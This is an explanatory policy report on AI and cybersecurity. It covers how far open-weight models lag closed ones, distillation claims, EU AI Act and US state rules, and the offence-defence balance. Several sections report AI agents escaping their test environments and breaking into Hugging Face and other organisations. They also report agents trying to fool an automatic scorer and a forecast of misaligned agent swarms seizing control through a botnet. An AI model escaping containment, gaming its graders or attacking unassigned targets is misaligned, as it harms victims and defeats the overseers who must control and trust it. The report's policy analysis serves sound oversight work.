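| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |

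Epoch's six to seven months and Raschka's three come from different tests, models and dates, so part of the difference has nothing to do with cybersecurity. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months on Epoch's general index, which suggests that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. But CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, and its estimate for GLM-5.3 differs from Epoch's by two to three months. All these figures are rough.

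A general index can give a shorter delay partly because an average hides weak spots. K3, for example, was only 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's method, yet it produced no full exploits in the government test. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, makes the same point about averages in Interconnects and expects open models to stay closest in coding. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought the model did better on benchmarks than in practice and guessed that it was about six months behind.

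AISI's two figures suggest another reason: long attacks are harder than separate tasks for open-weight models. AISI treats its result on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

How far an open model trails in ability also depends on how fast closed models are improving. Closed models improved so much in 2026 that an open model three months behind could lack more skills than one six months behind in a slower year. AISI estimated that open models were six to ten months behind in 2025.

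### Claims that Chinese models copy American ones

American officials say Chinese developers have kept up partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes a White House memorandum of April 23 that refers to "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns". According to the memorandum, the resulting models look comparable on selected benchmarks but do not match the originals' full performance. Lebovic says this is no longer always true and gives the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as a counterexample.

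The public evidence about particular models is mostly indirect. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 "may be" an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly explains some of K3's gains but nowhere near all of them, since many come from the model's size (2.8 trillion parameters).

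The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is so much weaker at exploits than at other work. This is plausible because a closed model that refuses to write exploits gives developers who train on its outputs few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open ones. GLM-5.3's results are some evidence against this, since Z.ai either did not depend on such examples or found enough of them.

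### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the delay as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the day a new closed model comes out. The maintainers use the full 90 days that coordinated disclosure normally allows, and a typical organisation then takes 43 days to install the patch, so the repair is complete after 133 days. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, the organisation has about seven weeks to spare. If it appears after 93 days, the patch has been out for three days and most machines are still vulnerable.

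Companies that repair their own code can do much better, but many open-source projects do worse, as Glasswing's backlog shows. A defender's head start also begins only when the defender gets access to the closed model.

Once an open-weight model has caught up, defenders also have less time to distribute each new patch. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security patches that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attack required only one click from the user. To solve this problem, Mozilla would have to deliver patches sooner after publishing them, not just find flaws early.

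If the delay stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive in March or April 2027. The NCSC also expects such models in 2027. AISI cautions that past delays do not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

### The dispute over open release

The main argument against releasing the weights of a model that is good at hacking is that nobody can undo the release. AISI calls the risk "persistent and irreversible". Misuse has also already begun. Axios reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be made to help them, and attackers have often chosen DeepSeek's models to run ARTEX.

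Open-weight models are also cheap. In November, the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. DeepSeek met 73 percent of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, so an attacker can make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's model.

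As a compromise, Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Partners can find serious flaws in two weeks, but most organisations need longer to install the patches.

Supporters of open release reply that defenders need models nobody can take away from them. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that a US ban on Chinese models would have denied the company that help. According to the article, such models could contain backdoors (hidden flaws that someone could exploit later), but this risk does not justify a ban.

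Governments have a similar worry after the US export controls of June, which also cut off public bodies in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one form of insurance for countries that cannot build their own, but find this insurance more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. A country can keep using a model it has downloaded but depends on foreign developers to publish the next one.

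Open weights also let outsiders study a model's internals, and one AISI team's safety research partly depends on this. However, Tom's Hardware reports that none of the 16 notable open releases counted by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, came with full information about the training data. Without that information, researchers can search the weights for a backdoor but cannot check whether someone planted one through the data.

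Some of these benefits are hard to obtain because K3 is too large for a small hospital or a small gang to run easily. GLM-5.3 was better at exploits and has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, so hardware is becoming less of an obstacle for both hospitals and gangs.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The danger of misuse is a strong reason for a developer to test a model thoroughly and withhold its weights if it is too dangerous. It is a much weaker reason for a government to ban a model that is already public, because the ban would bind law-abiding companies like Hugging Face without removing the copies that criminals hold. Uren (2026) concluded in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That was premature, since GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview and the restriction gave some defenders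 almost five months to prepare before GLM-5.3 arrived.

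## The European Commission's inquiry and the rules on dangerous models

Governments have more influence over models that companies keep on their own computers than over models with published weights, because they can ask those companies how they run their tests and fine them for carelessness. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has begun to question OpenAI and Anthropic about their tests, during which the companies' agents broke into Hugging Face and three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers a model that escapes from a test.

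### What the Commission has opened and what it has only asked

By December 6, 2026, the Commission had requested information but had not opened a formal case. Officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the break-ins before announcing them (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In August, the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

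On October 9, the Commission convened its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the panel that the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen mentioned the requests again in Dublin on October 14, without naming the companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had asked both companies for more because the documents they had volunteered were, in its view, insufficient.

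KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received their replies on November 24. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies, and how the two companies have changed their risk assessments since.

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quoted unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal investigations. They expected a decision in December but said it could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Its position had not changed two days later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

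Some outlets had already reported in October that an investigation was under way. That is true in the everyday sense, but "opening proceedings" has a narrower meaning in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), where it means starting a case that may end in a fine. The Commission can demand documents or test a model before opening proceedings, and it can close a case without finding that anyone broke the law.

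### What the Act requires

The strictest duties apply to makers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this category. Since August 2, 2025, makers of these models have had to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce the risks they pose. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks, so a developer has to consider harmful actions the model might take on its own as well as criminal use.

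The Act does not specify how a company must build a test environment, so any duty to contain an agent follows from the general duty to reduce risk, which is open to interpretation. OpenAI had warnings before the attack and resumed its cyber tests after closing the routes it knew about. A regulator would have to decide whether that was enough.

The rules on incident reports are more precise. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on July 20 and had informed the Commission by the time it announced it on July 21, so it seems to have met the deadline.

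The rules are less clear about which other incidents a company must report. An agent that takes over a few machines on its developer's own network may harm nobody outside, but it can be a warning of a worse escape, as OpenAI's experience showed. The Scientific Panel's experts worry that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Powers and fines

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as powers for cases that regular technical talks with a company cannot resolve.

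The Commission can also test a model itself. It may ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. It can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. When it hires outside experts, it must consider whether they have worked for the developer in the past year. This could make it hard to hire a company like Irregular, which has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

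In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The 7 percent limit mentioned in some reports applies to practices the Act bans outright. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce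 or increase the fine.

The timing may cause the Commission difficulty, because its new powers arrived just after the attack on Hugging Face, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* points out. The duty to reduce risks already applied in July, but OpenAI could object to a fine for something it did before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued into August or happened later, such as the escape that California says took place at OpenAI on September 20. It could also fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. It has time to build a case, because it can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

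### Whether the Act covers a test

The agents escaped during tests, and the Act does not cover most testing. Article 2(8), quoted in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its maker puts it on the market or into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. On this reading, the Act does not regulate the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

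Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that an agent is put into service when it escapes. The Act's definitions support him. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that putting a system into service means using it for the first time for its intended purpose, and nobody intended OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

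An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison fits the exemption's purpose, which is to protect the freedom of science, according to the recital (explanatory passage) that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It fits the wording less well, because under Article 2(8) the exemption ends when a company sells a model or puts it to use, and the article does not mention the harm a test might do.

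Other parts of the Act help the Commission more. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 covers risks from the development of a model. Companies must notify the Commission while they are still developing one of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations before a model first goes on sale and for suitable measures throughout its lifecycle. These passages suggest that the law also applies before release. OpenAI could reply that they only describe what a company must have done by the release date, so they don't apply to a model it never releases.

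The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, by which the Act means a planned trial with human participants and official approval. The agents acted on real systems, but that is a weak argument against applying the exemption.

The Commission's best case probably concerns models that were already available to customers or soon would be, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. It could examine whether each company's risk assessment for these models took account of what its agents had done, without judging the tests themselves. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar approach, which would treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

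### What American rules would have required

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so it was in force during the attack. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a shorter reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The table applies each deadline to the attack on Hugging Face, counting from July 20 and assuming the attack qualified as a reportable incident.

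| Rules | In force in July 2026 | Time to report | OpenAI's deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties yes, fines no | 5 days | July 25 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | 15 days | August 4 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | July 23 | $1 million for a first violation |

The assumption is doubtful for California. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deceit and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to fool the automatic scorer, and ExploitGym tests exploit writing, not deceit. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than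 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI could argue that stealing a few datasets and code repositories did not increase that risk. New York's law would probably raise the same question.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor visiting OpenAI in the spring might well have objected to a single credential that opened many test environments. An audit would have been less likely to stop the on-call staff from letting a suspicious run continue in June. The auditors will also start without a common standard, because the minimum standards for internal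 controls are not due until January 31.

On October 14, the day of Virkkunen's speech in Dublin, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. The European inquiry may lead to a trade dispute, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

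### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents got out, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint warning to organisations that might be attacked. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and adds: "The timeline is not years, it is months." AISI's results on Zero Energy, which surprised even the range's builders, came less than six months later.

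The agencies ask business leaders to connect fewer systems to the outside, install patches faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They admit that none of these five actions is new. Tighter control of logins and a rehearsed response would have helped Hugging Face. The agencies also recommend using AI for defence. But their statement imposes no duties, and they ask nothing specific of the companies that develop the models.

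### Attackers abroad, open weights and internal agents

Rules for developers affect attackers only indirectly. A criminal who uses ARTEX to break into a bank is already breaking the law almost everywhere, but it is difficult to identify and arrest them in a country that may not cooperate. A developer that follows the AI Act or SB 53 can ban the criminal, but they can then switch to a model from a less careful company.

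Open-weight models are not exempt from the EU's rules if they pose a systemic risk. The Commission could in principle order Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3 from the EU market, but that would not remove copies people had already downloaded. To have much effect, the Commission would have to act before the weights were released, against a company that may have little to lose in Europe. The main duties under California and New York law depend on a company's revenue as well as its model, so a small company can avoid them even if its model is very good at hacking. All six companies in the White House accord are American, so Moonshot is not part of it.

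The Act is unclear about agents that a company uses only for its own work, such as a powerful agent that maintains its developer's servers and is never sold. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the testing exemption ends when a company starts to use a system internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this view some support. It says a company that builds a model into its own system can sometimes avoid the rules if it uses the model purely for internal processes, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. California's law is more explicit. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and they normally have to send the state a summary of their assessments every three months.

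## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

How strict the rules for AI developers should be depends partly on whether their models help attackers or defenders more. A law that delays a model's release also delays repairs if defenders gain most, but it gives everyone else time to prepare if attackers do. Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this balance depends on the attacker's objective, the form of attack and the parties involved. For example, AI could make it harder to break into a browser that updates itself every few weeks and easier to break into a factory that runs on twenty-year-old software. People who seem to disagree about who gains more may therefore have different targets in mind.

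### Defenders gain after a rough transition

Carlini and colleagues, who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic, expected in April 2026 that defence would win in the long run but that the transition would be "fraught". Their main reason was that developers can use a model to catch many flaws in new code before it reaches users. They also expected models to write much of the hardened software of the future. They thought attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies released their models carelessly.

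Those who expect defenders to gain more cite fuzzing as a precedent. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a model can also write and use exploits, which a fuzzer cannot do.

Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, shares the hope. In an April speech quoted in ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*, he said AI could be "a net positive for cyber defence" if people "embrace it, secure it and shape it". Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* gives a more specific condition, that suppliers use AI to find and fix weaknesses throughout a product's life. Tidy's *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* gives another, that somebody secures the AI tools against misuse. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 four months after the speech made that condition much harder to meet.

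By November, Horne was warning of a possible "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", as Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports. He blamed flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that AI now lets attackers find and exploit very quickly.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had described the transition a year earlier in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. He expected a "rocky and uneven" path, with "quite a painful correction" for companies unable to use AI for defence, but thought the country would end up far better off. Even if he is right about the country as a whole, a small firm bankrupted by an attack in 2027 would not benefit from safer software in 2032.

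### Attackers gain where nobody can patch

When a system is hard to patch, better discovery of flaws helps attackers much more than the system's owner. For example, a water company may control its pumps with equipment whose maker has gone out of business. If a model finds a flaw in that equipment, an attacker can exploit the flaw at once, but the company has no patch to install. Even when a patch exists, installing it may mean stopping the pumps.

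ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* notes that energy companies and other critical industries still run many systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, some of which cannot support modern security controls. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises the NCSC's latest annual review, in which the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI in defence, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. A commenter in Professional Security's *RUSI Annual Security Lecture 2026, comment* cites an NCSC forecast that by 2028 AI will make it possible to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

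The owners can instead disconnect a machine, put it behind a firewall or replace it. The Record reports an NCSC warning that some old technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it. Carlini and colleagues say that models can also speed up the move from old systems to safer ones. This helps more with an old program that a company can rewrite than with a million old cameras in private homes, whose owners do not know that anything is wrong.

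### Amodei's case for slower development

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks defenders need more time than the present pace of AI development will give them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that, since about the summer of 2026, AI has increasingly helped to build its own successors, which makes progress faster and harder to control. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together against targets nobody had given them.

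Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" if it has greater abilities and a similar level of misalignment. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers run by one controller. He thinks such an attack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The forecast's claim about growing ability is better supported than its claim about a takeover of the internet. GPT-6 Astra and its successor took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, always failed. But a takeover of the internet would require exploits for a huge variety of systems. Many websites were slow to install the PHP2Shell patch, but most attackers failed because the sites ran differently built copies of PHP. The agents would also have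 to keep control while owners wiped their machines and internet providers cut connections. A large model cannot run on a hijacked router, so its developer could stop the agents by shutting down the computers that run it. Simple malware the agents left behind would keep working, though, and old devices without updates would be the hardest to clean.

The evidence on misalignment is mixed. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol often went after the bait and Astra never did, so a more capable model is not necessarily as inclined to attack. But one test with bait cannot rule out behaviour that appears only when many agents run for a long time. California also alleges that another OpenAI agent escaped in September.

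Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wants governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he considers a global pause unlikely and wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible.

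*Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Das that people who think they can control the speed of development are "just deluding themselves". If the companies with closed models did slow down but open-weight developers did not, defenders would lose some of the head start that restricted access gives them. The loss would be smaller if open-weight developers depend heavily on copying closed models, because they would then slow down too.

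Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction of Amodei's plan correct, as Das reports, but he emphasises the limits of present systems more. At a Dublin summit in October, he called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*, and said they were not major because the systems "aren’t that powerful yet". He said such incidents could become major in the next year or couple of years unless companies and governments do more to secure the systems, and he favours an international body that certifies models in proportion to their risk. Amodei's period ends in September 2027, so the two forecasts overlap, and they differ more in the scale of the harm they describe than in the date.

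Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* describes a survey of 272 AI experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The experts estimated a 12 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would have catastrophic results within five years, even with practical countermeasures. The study counts losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so Amodei's botnet would qualify. But the estimate covers weapons and cyberattacks together, so it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each.

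### Why some expect ordinary security to cope

Sceptics point out that AI has so far mostly helped attackers do familiar things. According to techUK, the NCSC saw attackers use AI in real attacks, but not in ways that made a new class of attack possible. ITPro reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: an attacker exploited a public-facing application, sent phishing messages, misused a valid account or exploited a remote-access service. Defenders already know how to make each of these harder. NCSC New Zealand concludes in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that effective security controls are still the best protection against exploits that AI finds.

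Past experience partly supports the sceptics. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies seldom shift the balance as much as people fear. According to a summary of this argument in *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, both sides in cybersecurity have become far more capable, but attacks have not become more common relative to computer use. Aybars Tuncdogan writes in RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* that when easy hacking tools such as Metasploit spread in the 2000s, defenders adopted them too, and human skill came to matter for the work the tools could not do. Tuncdogan expects the same with AI but thinks the period before defenders adapt is dangerous.

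The NCSC's evidence covers the year to August 31, 2026, so it leaves out the autumn's ARTEX attacks and everything after Astra's release. Familiar attacks can also do much more damage when they are cheap. Organisations have had decades to replace default passwords and install patches, and many have not done so even though they knew how. The sceptics are probably right that good ordinary security still works, but most organisations may not have it in time.

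### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory explains how AI could help attackers at first and defenders later. In their model, an attacker gets a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defenders have missed. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defenders find D. Neither number can be greater than N. The attacker can then expect this many zero-days:

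A × (N − D) / N

The attacker has the most zero-days when each side has found half the flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the defenders miss 90 percent of what the attacker found, which leaves the attacker with 9 zero-days. The attacker has 25 if each side finds 50, 9 if each finds 90, and none if both find everything.

When both sides search for flaws only a little, they mostly find different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more gaps to exploit. When both search a lot, the defenders find nearly everything and the attacker can find little that is new. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is of little use because an invader can walk around it, but a wall that covers the whole border stops the invader completely. AI lets both sides search more without spending more, so it moves them toward the second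 situation.

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which was roughly true of human researchers. Tuncdogan cites a RAND finding that zero-day exploits stayed useful for 6.9 years on average, which would be hard to explain if other people often found the same flaws. AI tools may find the same flaws more often, as the separate discoveries of the PHP2Shell weakness suggest. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours defenders. In the example with 50 discoveries each, complete overlap would reduce the attacker's zero-days from 25 to none.

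But this result assumes that a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it, when in fact it stays dangerous until somebody writes a patch and the owner installs it. Even writing the patch can take a long time, as Glasswing's backlog shows. If both sides find the same 50 flaws on Monday and the patches arrive in June, the attacker can use all 50 until then. The patches also reveal the flaws to attackers who had missed them. This assumption is the theory's weakest point when applied to software today, and because it is wrong, the period that favors attackers lasts longer than the formula predicts.

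Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose that each year developers add 20 flaws to a program and defenders remove half of the existing ones. The number settles at 40, where the 20 flaws removed each year equal the 20 added. If AI doubles the amount of new code and the code is no safer, the number settles at 80. Checking code before release, as Carlini and colleagues propose, would reduce the number of flaws added. According to techUK, the NCSC goes further and recommends technology that prevents whole classes of flaws, because manual patching cannot keep pace.

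Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left, though they report that diminishing returns would not change the basic pattern. N's dependence on the searcher is a harder problem. Mozilla found far more flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. Defenders may exhaust what one model can find and then face attackers with a better one, which would put both sides back near the start of the curve. Slower development would give defenders more time to exhaust what each model can find. This reason for Amodei's proposal is separate from the one about alignment.

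### A simple model with patches

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on installing patches. Suppose defenders find a share d of all flaws, and a particular organisation has installed patches for a share p of those. A random flaw is then closed with probability d × p. If an attacker knows k random flaws, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (dp)^k. For an attacker with five flaws, the results are:

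| Share of flaws found (d) | Share of those patched (p) | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 98% |
| 99% | 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 26% |

Better discovery alone hardly helps, because defenders leave half of the flaws they find unpatched. Better patching alone reduces the chance from 98 to 54 percent. Improving both reduces it to 26 percent, but AI can undo part of that gain by giving the attacker more flaws to exploit. With 20 flaws instead of five, the chance rises to 71 percent even when both discovery and patching improve.

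British officials have run into the same problem. An official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* says the government now finds flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find. *When AI leaves the lab*, which describes a government trial of such models, warns that deciding which flaws matter, reviewing them and writing patches must fit together without overwhelming staff.

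The model treats each patch as independent, but missed patches tend to cluster in the same organisations. If half of all organisations install every available patch and the other half install none, the average p is still 50 percent. With d at 90 percent, each organisation that patches has a 41 percent chance of an open flaw, while those that don't are certain to have one. This is closer to Whitehouse's division between those who can use AI for defence and those who cannot.

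Attackers also prefer flaws that many machines still have, rather than picking at random, so the true risk is higher than in the model. However, if both sides tend to find the same flaws, the attacker's five are more likely to have a patch already. New code keeps lowering d because nobody has searched it yet.

Even when a flaw is open, an attacker still has to exploit it, move through the network and do something harmful before anyone intervenes. If defenders stopped 80 percent of intrusions in time, the chance of serious harm would be at most about 20 percent in the worst row of the table and 5 percent in the best. Horne argued in a June lecture that breaches are inevitable but catastrophic effects are not. However, patches don't stop an attacker who signs in with stolen credentials, as Storm-0940 did after the ConnectWise break-in.

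### What measurements could settle

Anthropic's optimism depends on defenders eventually finding most of the flaws that matter. Researchers could estimate how close defenders are by having two teams search the same version of a program separately. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws and the other 50, with 30 in common. The first team has found 60 percent of the second team's flaws, so it has probably found about 60 percent of all the flaws, which would put the total at 100. Together the teams have found 80 of these. If they use similar models, they will miss the same kinds of flaws, and the estimated total will be too low. Repeating the search with each new model would show whether serious flaws are running out or better models keep finding more.

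Whether attackers keep an advantage against old systems depends on how many stay connected. Regular internet scans could count devices that no longer receive updates and measure how quickly owners of other systems install each important patch. Separate figures for banks, hospitals, small firms and homes would be much more useful than one average. If break-ins fell at organisations that patch quickly and rose at those that cannot, Anthropic and the NCSC would both be right.

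Testing the sceptics' case requires comparing organisations that follow ordinary advice with similar ones that do not. Britain could start with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the number of certificates grew by almost 20 percent in a year. If AI-assisted attackers begin to break into certified organisations nearly as often as uncertified ones, basic protections are no longer enough. The comparison would have to account for careful companies being more likely to apply for a certificate. AISI can test a narrower version of the same point on its next range, which has stronger isolation.

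Testing Amodei's forecast would require measuring how often agents attack systems that nobody told them to attack, and how much they could take over if they did. The evaluators he wants inside AI companies could count unauthorised attacks per million long runs and check whether the rate falls as models improve. AISI or a similar body could build a large cyber range with many kinds of machines and active defenders, then measure how long agents keep control once the defenders start to remove them. Waiting until September 2027 would settle less. A botnet on that scale would prove Amodei right about the danger, but if none appeared, the reason might be that companies had slowed down or made their agents safer.
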